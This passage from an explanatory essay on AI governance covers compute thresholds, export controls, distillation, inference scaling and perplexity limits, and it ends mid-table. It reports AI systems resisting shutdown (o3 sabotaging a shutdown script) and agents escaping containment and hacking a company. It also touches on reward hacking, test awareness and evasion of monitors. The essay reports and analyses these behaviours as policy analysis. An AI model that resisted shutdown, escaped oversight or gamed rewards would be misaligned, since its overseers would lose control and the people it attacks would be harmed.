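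That second outcome would support Marcus's view, but it would also be compatible with Sutton's, because a bigger network may simply be better at using a general tool. To distinguish between the two views, the experimenters would have to replace the human-made tool with one the model made for itself. For mathematics, this means giving the model Lean with an empty library and letting it build its own. For ARC-AGI-3, it means comparing the solvers Astra writes with solvers written by experts who know the games. If the self-made versions do as well once the model is large enough, then symbols matter but human knowledge of the subject doesn't. The bitter lesson is wrong about those tasks if the human-made versions keep their lead through a thousandfold increase in compute.

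Researchers could test the shorthand separately by making Astra keep its notes in ordinary sentences of the same total length and measuring how far the score falls. A small drop would mean that the notation ARC Prize admired adds little to Astra's performance.

Built-in symbols are the hardest to test, because someone would have to train two large models with the same data and compute, only one of them designed with machinery for variables or logic, and repeat this at several sizes. In the closest test so far, which was much smaller, Case and Danger added their symbolic solver to a neural one within the same contest limits and probably gained a few points. A company could run the larger test to find out whether Marcus is right about architecture, but it would be expensive, and the companies that could afford it are doing well enough with their current networks.

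## Which governance measures depend on compute being the main driver?

Lawmakers have had to act before researchers settle this dispute. The European Union, California and New York all decide which AI models need extra oversight largely by how much computation went into training them, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. If compute turns out not to be the main driver of progress, some of these measures will fail and others will work about as well as before.

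### Why regulators like compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm almost for free, which makes both hard to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern. Governments can detect it, because a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. They can count it, and they can withhold it, because a chip is a physical object that somebody has to ship. Few companies make the chips, too. A handful of firms dominate their design, the machines that print the circuits, and the manufacturing. (Miles Brundage, who later bet against Marcus, is one of the paper's authors.)

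Take a model with 400 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses on each token, and 40 trillion tokens of training text. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at top speed. The training run would need about 39,000 of these chips for three months, or nearly 100,000 if they averaged 40% of top speed. Newer chips are several times faster, but a project like this is still hard to hide.

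The case for governing AI through compute assumes that more training compute makes models more capable, that more capable models can do more harm, and that governments can see and withhold compute. If all three hold, a government can set a compute threshold above which developers have extra duties, use export controls to keep chips from rivals, and watch data centres for large training runs. Thresholds depend most heavily on the first assumption, because they use compute to rank individual models. Monitoring depends only on the weaker assumption that dangerous systems take a lot of chips to build or run.

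### The thresholds in force

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* traces the first compute threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked. The order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California and New York now use the same number, while the EU uses 10²⁵.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Further duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
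|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | None (no revenue test) |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report regularly on risks from internal use |
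| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The same as California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |

The EU also has a lower threshold, at roughly 10²³ FLOP. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a model that reaches it counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, images or audio. Its developer then has to keep technical documentation, with some exemptions for open-source models. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

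California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must contribute in one of a few specified ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York copied most of this, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

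New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models (JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). The legislature then replaced this with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). By comparison, a company with a turnover of $50 billion could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion.

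The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it doesn't cover companies whose models fall below the compute threshold. A firm with billions in revenue and a dangerous model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP has no duties under either American law. The EU Act is more flexible. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. A developer above the threshold can also try to show that its model isn't dangerous, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

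Most of the duties in the table would make sense whatever drives progress. A company can publish a safety plan or report an accident even if its model improved because of a better algorithm rather than more compute. These laws use compute mainly to determine which companies have these duties, and legislators could change that test without rewriting the rest.

### Which way should the line move?

At 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the example model is at almost ten times the EU's threshold and 4% below the American one. Both state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so its developer could cross the American threshold by adding reinforcement learning equal to 5% of the training compute, which would bring the total to 1.008 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

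Heim and Koessler advised against counting training after pretraining, because in 2024 it usually used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining and because downstream developers might fine-tune the same model many times. That advice is now outdated, since xAI has apparently used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A threshold that ignored reinforcement learning could miss half the compute used to train such a model.

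A bigger problem is that the same performance keeps getting cheaper. If the compute it requires halves every eight months, close to the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, the example model's performance falls below the EU threshold after

8 × log₂(9.6) ≈ 26 months

A developer could then build an equally capable model without triggering the presumption of systemic risk. When this will become possible is very uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. It would take nearly five years if algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year, and about one year if they improve tenfold a year.

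This is a reason to lower the threshold over time, but the growing number of large models gives regulators a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. France and Germany had already pushed to raise it and spare local companies some paperwork, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

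Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It should fall as algorithms improve if regulators want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. If they want to inspect only the few most advanced models, which are most likely to have unfamiliar abilities, it should rise. The EU AI Act allows either. It requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements as one reason. The threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

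### Hooker's critique and the first filter

Sara Hooker, who then ran a research lab at the AI company Cohere, thinks governments shouldn't use fixed compute thresholds at all. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She relates them to the bitter lesson and the belief that bigger is better, and argues that the link between compute and performance has become much less reliable. Neither the US nor the EU justified the threshold it chose, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

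Her examples are models like Falcon 180B, which did worse on a public leaderboard than Llama-3 8B, a model with less than a twentieth as many parameters. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because the gap in compute was much smaller than the gap in parameters. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, which multiplies parameters by training tokens, Falcon took about five times as much compute. Both models were also well below 10²⁵ FLOP. The comparison shows that a well-trained model can beat a badly trained one that used several times more compute, and a regulator should expect this near any threshold. It doesn't show that a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP can match the best ones of the same year. It also doesn't contradict the bitter lesson, since Sutton was comparing methods over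 decades.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, for example by covering a top percentile of each year's models. She would also combine compute with other measures in a risk index. An adjustable threshold solves the problem of ever more models crossing it, but a developer may not know whether its model is covered until its competitors have released theirs.

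Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They defend it only as a first filter for choosing which models get a closer look. They think the safeguards a model needs should then depend on evaluations of what it can do. Their best argument is that a developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test its abilities, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. They say Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are supposed to do.

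Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument if regulators do treat the threshold as a filter. A filter can tolerate many false alarms, because an evaluation can clear a harmless model. Misses are a much bigger problem, because regulators won't evaluate a model they never notice. The most serious objections to thresholds are therefore about ways to make a powerful model with little *counted* compute.

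### More thinking, same training run

One way is to give a model more inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained on

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP

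Ord rounds this to 10²⁷. The model's official training compute would still be 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. It would need only about 27 times the usual inference compute to perform like a model at the EU threshold.

Ord's main caveat is that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference doesn't help. The rule is also only a rough average, and inference helps much more with mathematics than with tasks people do by intuition. Developers have been raising the plateaus, though. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), extra inference did little for earlier models until reinforcement learning made it useful. Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning therefore captures only part of its effect, because the threshold leaves out the extra inference that reinforcement learning makes useful.

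Even training that a regulator does count can improve a model much more than would be expected from the compute it uses. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a model is pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP and these improvements use another 1%, its official total would be 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it might perform like a model trained with up to 2 × 10²⁵.

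Ord points out that legislators can't easily fix this by adding inference compute to the total. A training threshold applies to a model, while the amount of inference compute depends on what each user does with it. The same model could be under the limit when it writes a birthday poem and over it when it spends a week looking for security holes.

Using a model at large scale still takes a lot of compute, because every answer requires inference. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. For a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP with 91 billion parameters, the size that Chinchilla's ratio implies, a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. With 10,000 times as much thinking, it takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so after roughly 550,000 such answers the user has used more compute than the developer did to train the model. A criminal who needs one good hack can get enough compute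 for the extra thinking, but replacing a million office workers still takes a great many chips.

Ord also considers what happens if companies use the extra inference during training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The network played better with search than without it, so DeepMind trained it to predict the search's choices, then repeated the cycle with the improved network. By the end, the network without any search played about as well as a human professional. If this works for language models, a company could make rapid progress internally before it releases anything.

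The EU's method of counting compute seems to cover this kind of training, because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. But Ord objects that the Act requires oversight only when a company deploys the model in the EU. The American state laws address this gap better by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. This requirement matters more if companies keep their best models for internal use.

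### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, in which a student model is trained on a stronger teacher model's outputs, also keeps the official total low. Suppose a developer uses the example model as the teacher and has it generate a trillion tokens of worked answers, which takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer adds nine trillion tokens of ordinary text and trains a 30-billion-parameter student on the combined data, which takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold. This includes the compute used to generate the worked answers but not the 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher.

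In distillation, a student model trained on a teacher model's worked answers won't usually match the teacher at everything, but it may come close on the skills those answers cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation as one way a developer can get comparable capabilities while staying under a threshold. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended definition of a frontier model, as posted on the New York State Senate website, has no such clause, and California's definition never had one.

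EU rules partly address this. A small variant of a large general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose, and the Commission can designate a distilled model as posing systemic risk if it proves dangerous enough. Companies that modify someone else's model mostly avoid the developer's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, they normally take on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the example model, that's 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the systemic-risk threshold.

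Distillation only slightly weakens compute thresholds as a source of early warning. A student model has to learn from a teacher model, so as long as new abilities first appear in models with very large training runs, regulators can use a threshold to get warning before the distilled copies arrive. Thresholds are much less useful for controlling who has those abilities a year later.

### Do export controls keep rivals behind?

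The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, under rules it has changed several times. The theory is that a developer with fewer chips will train weaker models. If two developers have equally good algorithms and their compute grows at the same rate, the one with less compute reaches each level of ability later by

lag in years = log(*k*) ÷ log(*g*)

where *k* is the leader's advantage in compute and *g* is the yearly growth in effective compute. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 2.7-fold, *g* is 10.8. A tenfold advantage in chips is then worth a lead of just under a year.

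The measured gap is smaller than that. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had put the open-weight lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. By the formula above, a three-month lag corresponds to a compute disadvantage of only about 1.8-fold, and a lag of six to seven months to one of between 3.3- and 4-fold.

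If Chinese developers have much less compute than that, they must be making up the difference in another way. The US government's preferred explanation is distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Kimi's developer Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that one American official considered this the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Export controls on chips don't stop customers abroad from sending large numbers of queries to American models.

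Raschka's comparison also shows that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, although Amazon has no trouble buying chips. American companies may keep their best models closed, so this isn't a fair comparison between countries. But the gap suggests that access to chips is only one of several factors that determine how good an open-weight model is.

A short lag between Chinese and American models doesn't prove that export controls have failed, because without them the lag might have been shorter, or China might have been ahead. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a trailing developer's models if it trains with them in mind, and they leave out unreleased models. A fairer test would compare the compute used to develop Chinese and American models of equal ability, but Chinese developers publish too little for anyone to do that well.

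Controls probably have a more dependable effect on how many copies of a model a country can run. A country with a tenth of the chips can do roughly a tenth of the AI work, even if its models are just as good. This matters more as models use more inference. Ord expects heavy inference to make open-weight models less valuable and less dangerous, since users have to pay for the inference themselves. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* raises the opposite concern, that malicious users will turn to open-weight models as inference lets them catch up with closed ones. Both could be right, because a single attack needs far less compute than a national economy does.

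### Watching the data centres

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to monitor compute directly. Cloud companies could report large training runs, governments could keep an international register of AI chips, and software could check what kind of work a data centre is doing without revealing its customers' secrets. These measures don't require an exact relationship between compute and capability, so most of the problems with thresholds shouldn't affect them.

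The move to inference still makes monitoring harder. A large training run works best in one place, while inference can be spread across many smaller sites, so Ord warns that watching the biggest data centres will reveal less. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but that governments also need rules for inference. It says that engineers working on verifying inference and people proposing rules for it have mostly ignored each other.

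Sastry and colleagues worry that monitoring on this scale could violate privacy, leak trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, which seems right as long as dangerous systems need a lot of compute. But if Byrnes's guess about the brain is right, a program with the right learning algorithm could get thirty years of experience from about 10²³ FLOP. Ten A100s could supply that in a year, and monitoring industrial data centres would not detect them.

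## What governance would fit if a new architecture were the route?

A new architecture might still need a lot of compute. LeCun's video models improved as his team enlarged them, and an OaK agent would probably learn more in a data centre than on 20 watts. If AGI came from a system like that, governments could watch for it much as they watch for big language models now. A new method that needed little compute would be harder to watch for.

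If scaling continues to work, only a handful of companies could afford to build AGI. Outsiders could see their data centres, chip orders and power contracts, and would probably get months or years of warning from the trend in published models. But they would see the newest models late. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in Chinese. That gap is bigger than the one between Fable 5, from June, and Fable 5.1, from August.

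If AGI needs both scale and symbolic parts, the same companies would have the best networks, but a small firm could write the missing symbolic part and rent or download a network. Training the network would still take a lot of chips and power, but the symbolic part might be a few thousand lines of code, which nobody can detect from outside. So abilities could improve in jumps. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a harness with better memory, and a good symbolic part could have a similar effect.

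If a new method reaches AGI with little compute, a university group or a start-up could build it. Outsiders would have to rely on papers, job adverts and gossip for warning, and might get none.

### A cheap discovery

*Foom & Doom* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a brain-like learner could "foom", or jump very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent. It would have to work almost everything out for itself instead of imitating people, so an algorithm good enough to do this usefully would already be close to one that outdoes everybody. Byrnes guesses that the gap between the two is between zero and 30 person-years of research, which a team of 30 could finish in a year. He also expects training to need so few chips that export controls and limits on large training runs wouldn't stop anyone who knew the method. He is therefore pessimistic about existing efforts to delay or regulate AGI, and wants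 researchers to solve the safety problems before the algorithm looks impressive.

Computer chess gives some idea of how a published method spreads. DeepMind described AlphaZero in December 2017. Volunteers used the description to build Leela Chess Zero, which they trained largely on donated computers. By May 2019 it had beaten Stockfish in the final of a leading computer chess championship. Export controls would have made little difference. But DeepMind had used thousands of specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games, and the volunteers still needed well over a year.

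The figure of 30 person-years is the shakiest part of Byrnes's argument. Getting from the transformer to a useful assistant took far more work than that. Byrnes can reply that the brain manages without all that engineering, but nobody has found the algorithm he has in mind, so nobody knows how much engineering it would need. Finding it may also take far more compute than running it, because researchers would have to test many ideas that fail. In that case a big company would probably find it first, and everyone else could copy it cheaply if it leaked.

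Scaled models may help to find the new architecture. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. The route could therefore shift from scaling to a new architecture within a year or two, and inspectors inside the big companies would be best placed to see it happen.

Others who doubt scaling argue that if language models can't become AGI, there is more time, and lawmakers should concentrate on the harm AI does now, such as fraud, fake videos and invented legal cases. Marcus is fairly close to this view, since he expects the missing breakthroughs to take at least a decade. He and Byrnes agree that language models aren't enough, but disagree about how much warning the world will get of whatever replaces them.

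If one method fails, we still know little about when somebody will find another. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The average wait is 20 years, but there is a 23% chance that it arrives within five, and the year before it arrives would give no warning. A longer expected wait is a good reason to put more effort into present harms, but it doesn't justify ending preparation for the breakthrough.

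Present harms have also become more serious. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Those agents were language models, so someone who thinks scaling will never reach AGI can still want strict rules for them.

### What Marcus would do

Marcus has wanted regulation for years, and most of his proposals don't depend on which technical camp is right. He told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI needs a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and an agency that can monitor products afterwards and recall them. He also asked for an international body and public funding for safety research. His book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) adds data rights, openness about training data, legal liability and independent oversight.

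A drug-style review would work equally well for a transformer, a hybrid or an OaK agent, because the reviewers test the product. Its weakness is that it applies only when a company wants to release something. Byrnes expects that the dangerous version of a new method may never go on sale, because its developers would get from a toy to a superintelligence before they had a product. A company can also use a model internally for months, as Anthropic does. So the agency Marcus wants would need powers over research and internal use as well as products.

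### Duties that don't depend on FLOP

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue for regulating large AI developers instead of individual models. The rules might, for instance, apply to every company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research. These companies would have to protect their models from theft and report on how they use them internally, whichever architecture they were working on.

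New figures from Anthropic have strengthened the case for this. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less, 机器之心 reports. On compute alone, those models fall below the threshold in both American state laws. Kaplan argued that a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Such a developer would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so a test based on the whole company's spending would cover it.

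Whether a law covers developers based on their revenue or their spending matters for new architectures. LeCun's company has raised over a billion dollars and may earn very little for years. California's revenue test would exempt it from the heavier duties, while a spending test would probably cover it. Neither test would cover a small team developing a new architecture on cheap hardware.

Capability tests could in principle apply to those five people too, because a tester only needs to give a system tasks and see what it does. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure. A new kind of learner adds another problem, because a brain-like system would fail a law exam and a chemistry exam on its first day, while a chatbot that cannot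 learn anything new would pass both. A useful test would have to measure how fast the system improves, for example by letting it play an unfamiliar game for ten hours and comparing the last hour with the first. Chollet's definition of intelligence is a good guide to designing such tests, whether or not one accepts it as a definition of AGI.

Incident reporting doesn't depend on architecture either. The laws already in force mainly put the duty on large developers, but aviation has a system that would suit small laboratories better. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations they report. A graduate student whose program did something alarming could use a similar service. This only helps if alarming but harmless incidents come before harmful ones, and there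 may not be many if Byrnes is right about the speed of the jump.

Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without the government having to understand the technology. It works badly when the harm is much larger than the developer's assets. A start-up with $5 million can't pay for $10 billion of damage, so it has little reason to worry about the damage beyond what it can pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes compulsory insurance and extra damages in cases that came close to catastrophe in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An insurer would then have a reason to inspect the start-up. But nobody has a good way to price insurance for an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

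### Limits on research

If a dangerous method needed little compute and nobody could control it after publication, the direct answer would be to stop people from looking for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until it can be made safe, proposed this in a draft treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor runs above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

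A brain-like method could still get under these very strict limits. Fifteen H100s running at 40% of top speed perform 10²³ operations in about six months, which on Byrnes's guess is thirty years of human-level learning. A laboratory that didn't declare the run would be breaking the treaty, but it would have no registered chips for inspectors to visit.

The treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would matter most for a new architecture, but it is also the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily tell what a neuroscientist plans to do with a theory of the cortex. On Byrnes's account, such a theory might contain most of what is needed to build AGI. A ban broad enough to cover it would restrict brain research, and might cover work like Sutton's on networks that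 keep learning. It could also stop safety researchers from studying the systems they are worried about, unless the treaty made exceptions for them.

Governments have tried to keep scientific ideas secret before. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but gave up after other publications printed similar information. Officials in that case at least knew which information they wanted to protect. With AI, they would have to recognise the dangerous learning rule before anyone had shown that it worked. A narrower scheme, in which funders and journals review work on a short list of topics before publication, seems more realistic. Biologists have similar reviews for experiments that could make a virus more dangerous.

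*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar that has not become law, defines superintelligence by capability. The definition covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set rules. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

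A definition like this covers any architecture, at any level of compute. It may also cover products already on sale, since current models match people at a broad range of tasks. *Reason* magazine made this objection in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill also prohibits systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Common Dreams reports that it would ban programs capable of subverting shutdown commands. In 2025 the testing group Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down, but the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 runs out of 100. A court could reasonably rule either way on whether o3 would have been illegal, which is a problem in a law with 20-year sentences.

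This problem is worse for the student with an untested learning algorithm. Nobody can tell her in advance whether her program "can easily be modified" into a superintelligence, so a cautious university might stop her work even if it is harmless. Supporters can consistently answer that the bill is meant to encourage such caution, but this means restricting a great deal of ordinary research to prevent a discovery that may be decades away.

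### Limits set by perplexity

In November OpenAI proposed a limit on prediction ability. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token, and equals *e* raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI's best internal model that month had a loss of 0.732 on the company's code, which gives a perplexity of about 2.1. On average, its uncertainty was about the same as if two tokens were equally likely.

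Pachocki argued that better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, and expected more of them at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate the loss fell in 2026, OpenAI would reach that range two and a half to four months after November. He proposed that developers agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

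Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a training compute limit because perplexity reflects better algorithms and data, so the limit doesn't loosen as training gets more efficient. A METR employee, speaking personally in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), preferred perplexity to compute alone for roughly this reason.

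Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because their models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one divides the file into 400 tokens and the other into 500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warned that this effect would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. OpenAI employees replied that the effect is easy to correct for, and that dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove most of it.

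Kaplan's reply in December raised harder problems. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers could also make their loss look worse on purpose, for example by changing the training schedule. This would hardly affect sales, because customers don't pay for low loss. Making a finished product look weak, by contrast, would either reduce sales or require lying.

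Kaplan also worried that the limit would push companies towards smaller networks with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He called this result preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, checks on whether it can evade monitors, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would do some of the testing.

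A perplexity limit might slow progress to about 52% of the pace it would otherwise have, with an interval from 35% to 75%. This estimate comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which compared 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, and by 13.3 points a year among the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for closed models. Companies might also put much more effort into reinforcement learning once a limit stopped them improving pretraining, so a limit could probably halve the pace at most.

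The measure would do very little about a system that isn't a language model. It needs a probability for every token, but an OaK agent need not produce any, and a JEPA predicts representations of video instead. Adding a symbolic engine to a language model leaves the model's perplexity unchanged, so the measure would miss whatever the engine contributed. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z.

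A limit based on perplexity would class even people as far less capable than GPT-3. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse at this task than even small language models. Regulators could fix this by requiring capability tests for any system without a meaningful perplexity score, but then the tests, rather than the perplexity limit, would determine how those systems are regulated.

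### Are systems with symbolic parts easier to verify?

Belle and Marcus recommend hybrids partly because people can inspect and trust them. If that is right, a government might want to favour hybrids even if they aren't the fastest route to AGI.

Suppose the household robot has a rule that it must never pour boiling water while a person is within a metre. An inspector can read the rule, and a proof checker can show that the program never pours while the variable `person_near` is true. Neither can show that the variable is true whenever a person is that close, because a neural network sets it from the camera. If a million robots each made tea four times a day, somebody stood too close in 1% of cases, and the network missed one such person in a thousand, the robots would break the rule 40 times a day even though the proof was valid.

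*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) tries to address this with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI will stay safe according to that model, or quantifies the risk. The robot's model would have to include the camera's mistakes. This is a good standard for a chemical plant or a bank's payment software, where engineers can describe most of what matters. It is much harder to meet for an assistant that gives advice to teenagers, because nobody can write down what harmless advice is.

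Readability doesn't help much at scale either. An inspector could read four lines of Python about kiwis, but not Cyc's 25 million axioms. A computer can verify a proof far too long for people to follow, provided they can state exactly what they want proved. Such a check works just as well on the output of a pure neural network. A bank can block every transfer above £10,000 that lacks a human signature, whatever kind of AI requested it. This seems a stronger reason to put symbolic checks around AI systems than to require symbolic reasoning inside them.

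### Resilience

Most of these measures try to stop a dangerous system from existing or escaping. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on what happens afterwards. They accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

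Resilience means that society can absorb an attack or an accident and recover. A hospital with offline backups and a plan for working on paper can get through a week without computers, whether a person, a transformer or an OaK agent broke into the network. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse orders for dangerous viruses without knowing who or what designed the viruses. These defences don't depend on predicting which architecture will succeed, and they matter more if controls on chips stop working.

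They take years to build, though, and Kapoor and colleagues' view of the pace of change fits the first two cases better than the third. Banks and hospitals are slow to adopt new software, which delays AI's benefits and some of its harms, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for them. And if a system were far more capable than any group of people, backups and DNA screening might gain time without settling who ends up in control.

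The table gives a rough judgment of how each measure would do in the three cases.

| Measure | Scaling works | Scale plus symbolic parts | Cheap new method |
|---|---|---|---|
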